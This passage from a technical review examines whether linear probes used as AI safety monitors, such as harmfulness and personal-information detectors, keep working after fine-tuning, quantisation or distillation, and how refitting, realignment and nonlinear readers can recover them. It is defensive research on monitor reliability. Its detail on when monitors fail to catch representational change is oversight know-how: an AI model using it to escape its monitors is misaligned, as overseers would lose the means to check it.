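| Gemma-2-2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Meditron3-Gemma2-2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Nemotron-Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The Gemma dictionaries have 73,728 features each, so the 134 chat-only features are less than 0.2% of the total. The chat-only features include ones for false statements by the user, for the requested length of an answer and for several grounds for refusal. Another is active on questions about the model's own experience. Its activation reached 57 on a question about when the model had been scared and 16 on the same question about people. Adding the feature for harmful requests to the activations made the chat model open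 with a refusal when asked about making cheese.

The count of 134 may be too low because BatchTopK favours shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over one that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When the team removed this bias, they got more chat-only features but also more decoupled ones, and the number of features that passed their checks did not rise. The two zeros in the table may be too low for the same reason, so they don't prove that medical or reasoning training adds no new features.

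Crosscoders also cannot show whether a chat-only feature is new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell a feature learned in chat tuning from an old one whose pattern of activity has changed. The ratio ν does not help. Inputs where f_j is zero do not affect β, so ν can be close to zero even if the base model uses the same direction on those inputs. An investigator would have to run the base model on a wide range of text and look for activity along d_j,chat.

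### Base-model dictionaries as banks of fixed readers

Training a sparse autoencoder on the base model and applying it unchanged to the tuned one takes less compute. Each feature has strength ReLU(e_j·h + b_j), so it works like a fixed linear probe with a built-in threshold, except that nobody chose its label. The autoencoder usually has many more features than the activation has coordinates. If the features' reading vectors e_j span the whole space, no direction is perpendicular to all of them.

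This does not guarantee that a new feature will be noticed. If a change leaves a reading below its threshold, the output is still zero. A larger change may slightly shift many old features, none of which describes the new property, or it may end up in the reconstruction error. The investigator therefore has to examine the error on individual inputs as well as the features that fire.

Dictionaries trained on a base model transferred well to the chat model in some early tests, but not all. Tsatsos summarises a 2024 study in which Kissane and colleagues replaced a chat model's activations with a dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict the next word remained. For Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary preserved 98.85% of that ability and the chat model's own dictionary preserved 99.01%. On the first version of Gemma 2B, however, the base model's dictionary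 reconstructed the chat activations poorly.

Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. They found that base dictionaries reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse. The base model's features remained relevant in the chat model but fired in different patterns, a change they call feature drift. This is compatible with the result from Kissane and colleagues, who measured how reconstruction affects predictions, because a dictionary can reproduce activations somewhat less accurately without much harm to the average prediction. A dictionary can also reconstruct an activation well when its features fire on different inputs than before, so a single reconstruction score could easily miss feature drift.

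A small new feature can have almost no effect on the same average. In standardised coordinates, a typical activation in a model with 4,096 coordinates has a squared length of 4,096. A feature that adds 5 units on 1% of the inputs adds an average of 0.25 to the squared length, or 0.006%. A dictionary that normally captures 85% of the squared length would still score 84.99% if it missed this feature completely. Even on the inputs where the feature is active, it makes up only 0.6% of the squared length.

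Poor reconstruction can also mislead, by suggesting more damage to individual features than there is. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study models trained repeatedly on their own output. In Gemma, the reconstructions drifted strongly, by an amount that depended on depth, but the measures of individual features did not deteriorate to match. In one test of how well a few features could identify a concept, the clearest lasting damage was at the middle layer, while the early layer stayed largely stable. Adapting the autoencoder's dictionary to the changed model removed much of the damage at the middle layer.

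### Zero-direction probing

Pandey (2025), in *Zero-Direction Probing*, proposes to look for change where the base model shows no activity at all. Let H be a matrix whose n rows are base activations of length d. Its null space contains the directions perpendicular to every row, and so differs from the null space of a probe. Let V₀ hold k perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this space, and let Ĥ hold the tuned model's activations on the same tokens. The main measure is

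leak = ‖ĤV₀‖²

which is the total squared length of the tuned activations in directions that the base activations left empty. Because HV₀ = 0, any leak must come from the change ΔH = Ĥ − H. The measure needs no labels, and it covers the empty directions that a probe fitted with a penalty on squared weights cannot read.

The rest of the proposal is theory, and Pandey tested none of it on a real model. The first theorem concerns the matrix G = ΔHᵀΔH, whose eigenvalues measure how much the activations changed along a set of perpendicular directions. It proves that

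kλ_min(G) ≤ leak ≤ kλ_max(G)

This is correct. A leak of ε also implies that the largest eigenvalue is at least ε/k, so the activations must have moved by some minimum amount in at least one direction. But the theorem gives this bound for the smallest eigenvalue, which does not follow. If fine-tuning moves the activations along only one empty direction, the leak is positive and the smallest eigenvalue is zero.

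According to another theorem, changes confined to the empty directions have no effect on the model's output, up to second order in the size of the change. But the theorem assumes that the output is insensitive to those directions, so it cannot help an auditor who wants to know whether a leak matters. A third theorem bounds the leak from a low-rank update ABᵀ and gives zero leakage when the columns of B are perpendicular to the empty directions. Pandey's training algorithm for this purpose instead keeps the columns of B inside the empty directions.

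The proposed alarm thresholds are also hard to use. They are calculated as if the tuned activations were Gaussian noise, equally strong in every direction. With many tokens, this puts the threshold near k/d of the total squared length. For 100 empty directions out of 4,096, that is about 2.4%, so the rare feature from the example above, at 0.006%, would be far too small to trigger the alarm.

A simpler way to set a threshold is to measure the base model's own leak on fresh inputs. If H has fewer rows than columns, it has empty directions only because the sample was small, and the base model will be active along some of them on other text. A tuned model therefore counts as changed only if its leak exceeds the base model's. With this correction, the leak is a reasonable screening tool, though not a guarantee.

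### When an unread change matters

A probe reads one direction out of thousands, so fine-tuning will nearly always move activations mostly outside that direction. Much of this movement may have no effect on what the model does, because later layers may barely respond to some directions. A large δ is therefore not by itself evidence of a change in behaviour.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports an experiment that goes beyond size. It replaced the tuned activation with the base activation along the average difference δ̄ and nowhere else:

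h_new = P h_base + (I − P) h_tuned, with P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖²

Replacing activations along δ̄ increased next-token prediction error on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested, which suggests that the shift along δ̄ matters for prediction. Random directions are a poor baseline for this result because later layers may ignore them. The comparison instead used differences between pairs of activations that the base model had produced on chat text. Replacing activations along these directions usually had almost no effect.

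On ordinary web text, removing the shift made Qwen3 and Llama predict slightly better, which fits the team's view that the shift is a form of overfitting. The result for Gemma 3 was less clear because its activations had changed so much that replacing them along almost any direction did some harm. The effect of δ̄ still stood out on the fine-tuning documents, but not on web text.

For broad chat tuning, the best evidence comes from a test by Minder and colleagues. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest r_j, added half of them at a time to the base model's activations, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens of a response, adding the half with the higher r_j reduced the divergence by 50% compared with unmodified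 base activations, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%.

Even with all the crosscoder's features, 41% of the gap over full responses remained. The part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did reconstruct. An auditor who tests only the features in a dictionary can therefore miss changes that affect the output.

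## How to tell a rotated representation from a lost one

The new features in the previous section didn't change the direction that encodes the probed property. Fine-tuning can also change that direction while harmful and harmless requests still form two separate groups of activations. A fixed probe then scores worse, but you can't tell from its scores alone whether the representation has rotated or the property has been lost. It helps to calculate first how much a given rotation should lower the score.

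### The cosine rule

Suppose that in the tuned model each class forms a round cloud of activations, normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, and that the centres of the two clouds lie a distance D apart along a direction û of length 1. The best linear probe reads along û and finds a class separation d' of D/σ. The fixed probe reads along ŵ, at an angle θ to û. Along ŵ the centres are only D cos θ apart, while the spread is still σ because the clouds are round. So

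d'(fixed) = (D/σ) cos θ = d'(best) × cos θ

and the fixed probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation. The formula AUC = Φ(d'/√2) converts this into an AUC, here for the running example, where d' is 2, and for a property with twice that separation.

| Rotation | Share kept | AUC if d' = 2 | AUC if d' = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.921 | 0.998 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.890 | 0.993 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.841 | 0.977 |
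| 60° | 0.50 | 0.760 | 0.921 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The cosine of an angle falls slowly at first, so a sizeable rotation is easy to mistake for no change. In the running example, a 30° rotation lowers the AUC by 0.031. With 100 test prompts in each class, the standard error of an AUC near 0.92 is about 0.02, so an investigator could attribute the drop to noise. For the better separated property, the same rotation lowers the AUC by only 0.005, and even a 60° rotation leaves it at 0.921, which most people would consider good.

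A large rotation can make a feature look lost when it is still there. At 90° the fixed probe is at chance, although a refitted one would still reach an AUC of 0.921. If fine-tuning rebuilt a feature along a random direction, with the typical cosine of 1/64 to w, the fixed probe's AUC would be about 0.51.

Some rotations leave a probe's scores unchanged. Real clouds are not round, so logistic regression usually picks a w that differs somewhat in direction from the line between the class means. Say the means differ by 2 units along w and by 1.5 units along a perpendicular direction p. If fine-tuning moves the 1.5 units from p to another perpendicular direction q, the difference between the means turns by about 50°, but every score can stay the same because the movement is entirely in the probe's null space.

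### Rotations of 17° to 35° with little loss

Tsatsos measured the angle and the loss for four base models. Each had two successors, a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and the base model developer's instruction-tuned chat model. To find the angle, he subtracted the mean activation over the safe XSTest prompts from the mean over the unsafe ones, then compared the direction of this difference in each base model with its direction in each successor. To find the loss, he divided the fixed probe's d' by the d' of a probe refitted on the successor, which gives the share of d' that the fixed probe keeps.

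| Base model | Successor | Rotation | cos θ | Share kept | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | distilled | 34.9° | 0.82 | 0.98 | −0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled | 35.1° | 0.82 | 0.88 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled | 31.2° | 0.86 | 0.92 | +0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled | 30.5° | 0.86 | 0.95 | +0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.83 | 0.91 | −0.006 |
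| Llama-3.1-8B | instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.91 | 0.90 | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.95 | 0.88 | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.96 | 0.99 | +0.006 |

A fixed probe's AUC can rise even as the direction rotates, when fine-tuning also moves the classes apart. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a refitted probe had a d' of 2.34, compared with 1.80 on the base model. The fixed probe had a d' of 2.05, so its AUC also rose. The fixed probe's results alone would have shown an improvement and no sign of a rotation.

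After distillation, the fixed probes kept 6 to 16 percentage points more separation than the cosine rule predicts. For the distilled Llama model, the rule predicts an AUC of 0.886 for the fixed probe, and the measured value was 0.897; a refitted probe reached 0.930. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lay perpendicular to w, as in the example with p and q. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The interval for any single family is wide (0.10 or more either way), the overall p-value of 0.035 is based on only four numbers, and after instruction tuning two families were above the prediction and two below it. The clouds may also not be round enough for the rule to hold within a few points.

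A turn of 30° or more probably doesn't indicate damage specific to the harmfulness feature. Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way as the safety direction, but from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five of the labels covered every way to split the eight groups of prompts into two halves. The other three marked prompts that begin with "How", prompts longer than the median, and prompts with a capitalised word after the first. In three of the four distilled models, the safety direction turned slightly further than all 35 group-split directions, and in the fourth it turned slightly less than any of them, with margins of about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length turned further than the safety direction in every family.

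The measured rotation also depends on the method. Tsatsos divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations before comparing directions. In raw coordinates, the cosine for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he held out, because a few coordinates with very large values dominate it. Comparing the weight vectors of the old and refitted probes gave cosines of 0.67 to 0.77, or angles of 40° to 48°. He does not count these as rotations, because two probes with a penalty on their weights can differ even when the class difference has not moved.

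Sampling error alone can also produce an angle. With 4,096 standardised coordinates, the difference between the means of 200 and 250 prompts carries a random error about 6 units long, three times the class difference in the running example. Both models processed the same prompts, so they share much of this error, and correcting the cosines for noise changed them by at most 0.03. If the two checkpoints had processed different prompts, they would not share this error.

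In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tested the fixed probe on checkpoints that other researchers had trained from these base models by reinforcement learning alone, and its AUC changed by at most 0.002. He set the result aside because the activations had hardly changed. Their cosine similarity to the base model's activations for the same prompts was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. A probe cannot fail when the activations barely change, so a paper claiming that a probe still works after training should report how much they changed.

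The probes had lower AUCs on OR-Bench than on XSTest even before being moved to a successor model. The move again lowered AUC only slightly (by at most 0.015), and on the instruction-tuned models it raised AUC by 0.011 to 0.053. Tsatsos describes these results as similar observed accuracy, not proof of equivalence, because the intervals on XSTest allow a loss of up to 0.045 for one distilled model. He did not test behaviour, so the results concern only what a linear probe can decode.

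### Why Duan found frequent failures

Duan got a much less reassuring result from a study of 2,520 cells, each a combination of a model, a monitored property, an update, a layer and a random subsample for training the probe. Both models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, were already instruction-tuned. Some updates quantised the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. The others added LoRA adapters for following general instructions, for safety or for removing personal data, including one adapter that Duan trained on top of a quantised model.

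After quantisation, about 2% of the cells lost 0.05 or more in AUC. After fine-tuning, the share was between 43% and 54%, depending on the type of adapter, and one fine-tuned cell in seven ended with an AUC below 0.70. The number of cells overstates the amount of evidence, because merging an adapter into the weights causes almost exactly the same failures as running it separately, and the subsamples share a model and a test set. Removing these near-copies reduces the 1,680 fine-tuned cells to 192 combinations, but the difference from quantisation is still far too large to be due to chance.

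When Duan refitted the probe in 42 cells, the median refit recovered 98.1% of the lost AUC, so little of the damage came from losing linearly decodable information.

This conflicts with Tsatsos less than it seems to. The most stable of Duan's four monitors also used XSTest, and it had large drops in 7.9% of its cells. That figure includes quantised cells, which rarely fail, but even if all 50 large drops were in fine-tuned cells, they would affect only 12% of the fine-tuned cells.

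The AUC scale accounts for part of the difference between the monitors. The last two columns of the table below come from applying the cosine rule and the bell-curve formula to Duan's median AUCs, which cover all updates, including quantisation.

| Property | Median AUC before | Cells with large drops | Rotation that would cost 0.05 | Median loss of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57% | 36° | 31% |
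| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | 36% | 38° | 12% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21% | 45° | 12% |
| Safe or unsafe (XSTest) | 0.993 | 8% | 50° | 8% |

The AUC is less sensitive near the top of its range, so the last three monitors differ much less in lost separation than their rates of large drops suggest. The monitor for personal information stands out on both measures, so the AUC's uneven sensitivity doesn't explain its fragility.

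Tsatsos and Duan also summarized their results differently. Tsatsos averaged over held-out groups of prompts, which can hide a large drop in one group. When he used one fixed layer for the distilled Llama model, the AUC fell by 0.125 on prompts about historical events and by 0.062 on prompts about privacy. Duan would have counted both as large drops. Tsatsos also chose layers where the classes were well separated, while Duan gave equal weight to six depths from layer 4 to layer 24.

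### Refitting, realigning and controls

An investigator with a falling score can get quite far with a few additional measurements, taken in order of how much they assume.

The first step is to check the fixed probe's d'. If it has not fallen, the classes are still separated along w, even if the representation has changed in other ways. Results at a fixed threshold can change even when the classes remain separable, so it helps to measure d' or AUC too. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that fine-tuning moved activations across a fixed probe's boundary, while a freshly trained probe could still separate the classes.

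The next step is to refit the probe on the new activations and test it on the same held-out prompts. If it does well where the fixed probe does badly, some weighted sum of the new activations still separates the classes, but this may not be the old feature in a new direction. Suppose safety training erased a feature for harmful content and added one for being about to refuse. Because the model refuses most harmful requests, the refitted probe would get a high AUC by using the refusal feature. Testing the probe on harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses can show which feature it uses, since the two features differ on those requests.

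A refitted probe can also use the wording of the prompts as a substitute for the lost representation. Tsatsos trained a classifier on short sequences of characters from the XSTest prompts, with no access to a language model, and it reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest and 0.640 on OR-Bench. The Llama probe's AUC on OR-Bench was 0.669, so a refitted probe that recovers to that level may be detecting little more than alarming words.

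Realignment avoids the labels. The investigator runs both checkpoints on a set of unlabelled prompts, records the pairs of activations, and looks for a matrix A and a vector c such that A h_tuned + c is as close as possible to h_base on average. This is an affine map, meaning a linear transformation plus a shift. The fixed probe then scores the mapped activations:

w·(A h_tuned + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h_tuned + (w·c + b)

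The right-hand side is also a linear probe on the tuned model, with weights Aᵀw. If we fit A by ordinary least squares, these are exactly the weights we would get by training a new probe to predict the old probe's scores on the base model. Realignment is therefore a kind of refitting that uses the old scores in place of labels. It carries over the old probe's mistakes, and it can also rely on substitute features. If the harmfulness feature is gone but a weapons feature remains, the map will use the weapons feature to predict the old scores. A map that can only rotate the whole space is much less able to do this, so a repair by rotation alone is stronger evidence that the old representation survived.

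The prompts used to fit the map A have to be separate from those used to test the probe. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, A has almost 17 million entries. With fewer than 4,096 pairs of activations, least squares can usually reproduce every base activation in the fitting set exactly, even if the map fails on other prompts.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells with separate prompts. Of these, 105 had not deteriorated enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111 by a generous criterion, which required a cell only to regain half of its lost AUC or rise above 0.70. The AUCs themselves are more convincing. The monitors for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and the best label-free repair brought them to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model. The monitors for harmful prompts returned to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951 originally.

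Duan added two controls. The first was a map fitted on shuffled pairs, each combining the base activation for one prompt with the tuned activation for another. Such a map can learn where the two sets of activations lie but not which points correspond. The second was a random rotation in place of the fitted map. Both made the probes perform much worse than they did with no map. The shuffled pairs are the more informative control because they show that the repair depends on matching inputs. A random rotation makes the probe read an arbitrary direction, and nearly any sensible map would do better, so this control mainly guards against errors in the evaluation. Neither control can detect a substitute cue, since cues that correlate with the property also survive in correctly matched pairs.

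The combinations call for different conclusions. "High" here means close to the probe's result on the base model.

| Fixed | Refitted | Realigned | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The classes are still apart along w; a moderate rotation or one in the null space remains possible |
| Low | High | High | The separation has moved, and an affine map recovers it |
| Low | High | Low | The refitted probe uses a substitute cue, the map had too few pairs, or the change is not affine |
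| Low | Low | High | The refitted probe had too few labelled examples |
| Low | Low | Low | No weighted sum recovers the property, which may be gone or in a nonlinear form |

Intermediate results are common, and it is better to give them as shares of d' than to force them into a row.

### Drift that is not a rotation

In these studies, "rotation" means that the difference between two class means has changed direction. The whole activation space usually won't have rotated rigidly. A rigid rotation preserves all lengths and angles, while fine-tuning can also stretch some directions and mix one into another.

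Mixing another feature into a fixed probe's direction can make the probe less accurate without rotating the difference between class means. In the running example, suppose a direction perpendicular to w encodes prompt length, which is unrelated to harmfulness and has a standard deviation of 2 along that direction. If fine-tuning adds each prompt's position along that direction to its position along w, the class means don't move, so the measured rotation is 0°. But the spread along w grows from 1 to 2.24, which lowers d' to 0.89 and the AUC to 0.736. A refitted probe can subtract prompt length and restore the AUC to 0.921. Measuring the rotation angle therefore can't replace refitting the probe, whether the angle is large or small.

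Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined how much of real drift is a rigid rotation, using small transformers with 256 numbers per activation. The models were trained on 120,000 synthetic stories that followed a template, so the facts that an activation could contain, such as a character's name, were known exactly. The accuracy of probes from one checkpoint fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs restored it completely. This method also worked between models trained from different random starts, in all nine cases.

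Dingeto then tested more restricted maps. A rotation of the whole space recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Nearly full recovery required a non-orthogonal change (one that alters lengths or angles) of rank 16 to 64, where rank is the number of independent directions the change acts on. Maps of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost nothing. Only one of the three pairs compared a model with its own later checkpoint, and the other two compared models from different random starts, so "about half" is not a reliable estimate for fine-tuning a large language model. The result does show that an investigator who tries only a rotation can mistake repairable drift for a lost representation.

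Leask and Al Moubayed reduce the dependence on coordinates in another way, by writing a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations. This causes no loss of performance on the task, and they describe the resulting probes as invariant to affine transformations. In this method, probing by analogy, the investigator carries over the ten inputs and their weights instead of the direction's 4,096 coordinates. If fine-tuning turns every activation h into Ah + c and the weights add up to zero, the same sum over the new activations gives A times the old direction. The difference between the class means changes in the same way. Plain dot products with the new direction reproduce the old scores only if A is a rotation, so a general A needs a further correction for stretching. Using this method, they found that in some cases simple transformations partly explain why probes transfer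 poorly from base to fine-tuned models, and that the structure of the space had changed less than other methods suggested.

Representations are sometimes lost, at least to linear probes. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small public language model, with extra outputs trained to predict which of 64 chosen words had occurred in the recent text. Probes for two groups of these words reached AUCs of 0.983 and 0.992. When training continued without the extra outputs, these AUCs fell to 0.827 and 0.849 within 250 steps and to 0.789 and 0.812 after 2,000, close to the level of a model that never had the outputs. The AUC of a probe for other words stayed at about 0.80 throughout. Dingeto refitted every probe at every checkpoint, so a change of coordinates cannot explain the fall, though a nonlinear probe might still recover the words.

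### Which directions fine-tuning moves

If fine-tuning applied one affine map to all activations, a few thousand pairs of any kind would be enough to undo it. There is a reason to doubt that it does. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a two-layer linear network with the output vᵀBx, where B turns an input x into features and v combines the features into a prediction. Let the rows of X be the training inputs and r the list of prediction errors. The gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

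2v rᵀX

If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, then Xu = 0, so the gradient does not affect Bu and the features along u stay fixed throughout training. Training changes features only for the part of an input that lies in the span of the training data. The output weights v adapt to the changed features and fit the unchanged ones badly.

Deep networks follow this pattern loosely. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on animal photographs. Its features moved an average distance of 0.0188 for images like the training images and 0.0167, only 11% less, for other kinds of the same animals. When the team trained the output layer alone before training the whole network, the features moved nearly 20 times less in both groups. Most of the movement thus came from starting with a random output layer. Language models normally keep their pretrained output matrix during fine-tuning,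 so this source of distortion should be weaker in them.

Duan's results partly fit the idea. Probes for harmful prompts deteriorated mainly under the safety adapters and lost only 0.017 under the privacy adapter. But the probes for personal information lost more than 0.1 under the safety adapters too, and the XSTest probes held up well under safety training, so closeness to the training data evidently isn't the only factor. Duan suggests that personal information may occupy directions with little variance, which fine-tuning displaces more easily.

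Developers can also limit how much representations move during fine-tuning. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a penalty for changing how each weight matrix acts on the directions it amplifies most. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.1 on benchmarks outside mathematics before it was trained on mathematics. Afterward it averaged 53.4 with the penalty and 52.7 without it. The penalty also kept its activations closer to the original ones. That should help a fixed probe, but limiting the rotation of weight matrices doesn't guarantee that any particular difference between classes stays the same.

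Realignment depends on the choice of paired prompts as well as their number. If the fine-tuning data were medical, a map fitted on general chat may describe the change on general chat well but be wrong for medical questions. The investigator should include prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, prompts that don't, and prompts of the kind the probe will be used on, and check the map's error on each kind separately.

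## How to check for information stored in a nonlinear form

When fixed, refitted and realigned probes all fail, the activations may still determine the property in a nonlinear way, as a small example shows.

### Four clusters

Suppose the property depends on two coordinates, x and y, of the tuned model's activations. The inputs fall into four equally common clusters at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an input is positive if xy > 0. The positives then occupy two opposite corners of a square and the negatives the other two.

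A linear score w₁x + w₂y + b takes the values b ± (w₁ + w₂) on the positives and b ± (w₁ − w₂) on the negatives, so the scores of both classes are symmetric around b. Every pair in which the positive scores higher than the negative therefore has an equally common mirror-image pair in which the positive scores lower. This makes the AUC exactly 0.5 for any weights. The same holds if the clusters are equal round clouds instead of points.

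Accuracy can be higher than this suggests. A threshold of 1 on the score x + y classifies only the cluster at (1, 1) as positive. This is correct for three of the four clusters, or 75% of the inputs, even though the score ranks positives no better than chance.

The sign of the product xy classifies every input correctly. If each coordinate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, it is still right about 96% of the time.

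A code like this arises when the direction for a property flips with the context. Let x be 1 for English prompts and −1 for French ones, and let y be 1 for harmful English prompts and harmless French ones, and −1 for the rest. Within each language, y separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, but its sign is reversed between the two languages. A similar case is a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could at first recover the colour of a piece only with nonlinear probes. Neel Nanda then found that linear probes work if they predict whether the piece belongs to the player whose turn it is. On an occupied square, colour is the product of that property and whose turn it is, with each coded as 1 or −1.

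### A replacement code or an additional one

If fine-tuning replaces the linear code in the running example with the four clusters, the fixed probe's AUC falls from 0.921 to 0.5. The AUC would also fall to 0.5 if fine-tuning completely erased the property, and refitting a linear probe wouldn't distinguish the two cases either.

Fine-tuning could also keep the separation along w unchanged and add the four clusters in the probe's null space. The fixed probe's AUC then stays at 0.921, and a refitted probe does no better, because no weighted sum can use the clusters. This matters to anyone who plans to remove the information by deleting w from the model, since the clusters would still encode it. To find them, an investigator has to remove the linear code first.

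### Removing everything a linear probe can learn

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out how to do this with the smallest possible change to the activations. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, replaces each activation h with

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where μ is the mean activation. The matrix W whitens the activations, which means that it rescales them until all directions have equal variance and no correlation. P picks out the part that correlates with the label, and W⁺ converts that part back to the original coordinates. For a yes-or-no property, this removes a single direction. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, it removed 17 dimensions, while an older iterative method removed 360 and still left classifiers better than the majority guess.

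The method relies on the fact that no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. The "if" direction follows from convexity, because the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. If the classes share a mean activation, a linear predictor gives them the same average score, so guessing that score for every input does at least as well as the predictor.

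The words "convex loss" limit the guarantee. In the four-cluster example both class means are (0, 0), so logistic regression, whose loss is convex, settles on zero weights and never finds the rule that is right 75% of the time. When Lee and Kondor embedded such clusters in 64 dimensions, their linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies of the two classes.)

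*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee also doesn't cover the AUC. Suppose all negatives score 0, 90% of positives score 1, and the other 10% score −9. Both classes have a mean of 0, but the AUC is 0.9. An AUC above 0.5 on erased activations therefore doesn't prove that the erasure was done incorrectly.

Erasure also doesn't prevent a nonlinear probe from recovering the labels of the four clusters. The class means are already equal, so erasure leaves the activations unchanged, and the product xy still gives every label.

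The erasure has to work on prompts that were not used to fit it. If it were fitted on 450 prompts with 4,096 coordinates, it would equalise the class means on those prompts but not on new ones. Belrose and colleagues used about four million tokens to fit their erasure in large language models. An investigator with a few hundred prompts would first have to reduce the number of coordinates.

### Which readers to try, and in what order

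Moving a fixed nonlinear reader from the base model won't help much. One direction separates the classes there, so a quadratic reader has no reason to learn a product that only appears after fine-tuning. The richer readers need training on the tuned activations, and for comparison on the base ones. It makes sense to start with those that can do least on their own:

1. Linear probes fitted separately to groups of prompts, for instance by language, topic or format. If these work and the pooled probe fails, the direction depends on the group.
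2. A rank-1 quadratic reader, which multiplies two weighted sums and adds a third.
3. Several such products, or a full quadratic on a reduced set of coordinates.
4. A small neural network.
5. A reader designed for one suspected code.

A result by Lee and Kondor supports trying quadratic probes before neural networks. They showed that models with equal outputs can have final activations that differ by an affine map, so they want a family of probes to be stable under invertible affine changes of coordinates. This means that for every probe in the family, and every such change, the family also contains a probe that gives the same scores in the new coordinates. They also want the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions, so that it contains all sums and multiples of its members and each member is specified by finitely many coefficients. They prove that, apart from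 the family containing only the zero function, the only such families are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of coordinates.

Neural networks can still be used as readers, because their first layer can also absorb an affine change. The theorem leaves them out only because networks of a fixed size do not form a linear space. It does count against some shortcuts, such as using only a subset of the products of coordinates. Lee and Kondor fitted a reader that used just 50 products, then changed the coordinates while keeping the same 50 products. Its R², the share of variance explained, fell to −18.3, which is far worse than guessing the mean. A full quadratic, converted to the new coordinates by algebra, reproduced its old scores to machine precision.

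If a quadratic probe fails, a probe of higher degree may still find the information. Lee and Kondor also placed points around a circle with alternating labels. Four points give the four-cluster example, which needs degree 2, and each additional pair of points raises the required degree by one. They tested up to degree 8. In every case, probes one degree too low stayed at chance, while probes of the required degree reached at least 0.985.

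The number of coefficients in a polynomial probe rises quickly with its degree. For 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe has 4,097 coefficients and a full quadratic probe has about 8.4 million. A rank-1 quadratic probe has about 12,300, so it comes second in the list.

Lee and Kondor compared these readers on subject–verb agreement in three small Pythia models. They trained 30 linear probes on the subject and 30 on the verb, then used another reader to predict from the 60 scores whether the two words agree in number.

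| Model | Linear reader, AUC | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The rank-1 reader scored 16.8 to 20.0 points higher than the linear one. The full quadratic reader overfitted, with a training AUC of at least 0.995. The linear reader beat chance, probably because singular and plural are not equally common, which gives the two classes different means.

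Two words agree if both are singular or both are plural, so agreement is a product by construction. The result shows that a rank-1 reader finds a product efficiently when one exists, but not that the models had stored agreement anywhere.

The choice of coordinates matters as much as the choice of reader. Readers trained on the raw activations of both words did 20 to 32 points worse than the rank-1 reader did on probe scores. Principal components, the obvious alternative, can miss the property. In Lee and Kondor's synthetic test of transferring probes between two spaces, adding 56 irrelevant dimensions reduced the balanced accuracy of a method based on principal components from 0.996 to 0.573.

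### Circles and magnitudes

Researchers have found several representations in trained networks that don't use a single direction for each property. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar sparse autoencoder features and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week around a circle in calendar order. The months form another circle.

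They then tested the circle on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They replaced the starting day's two circle coordinates with those of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

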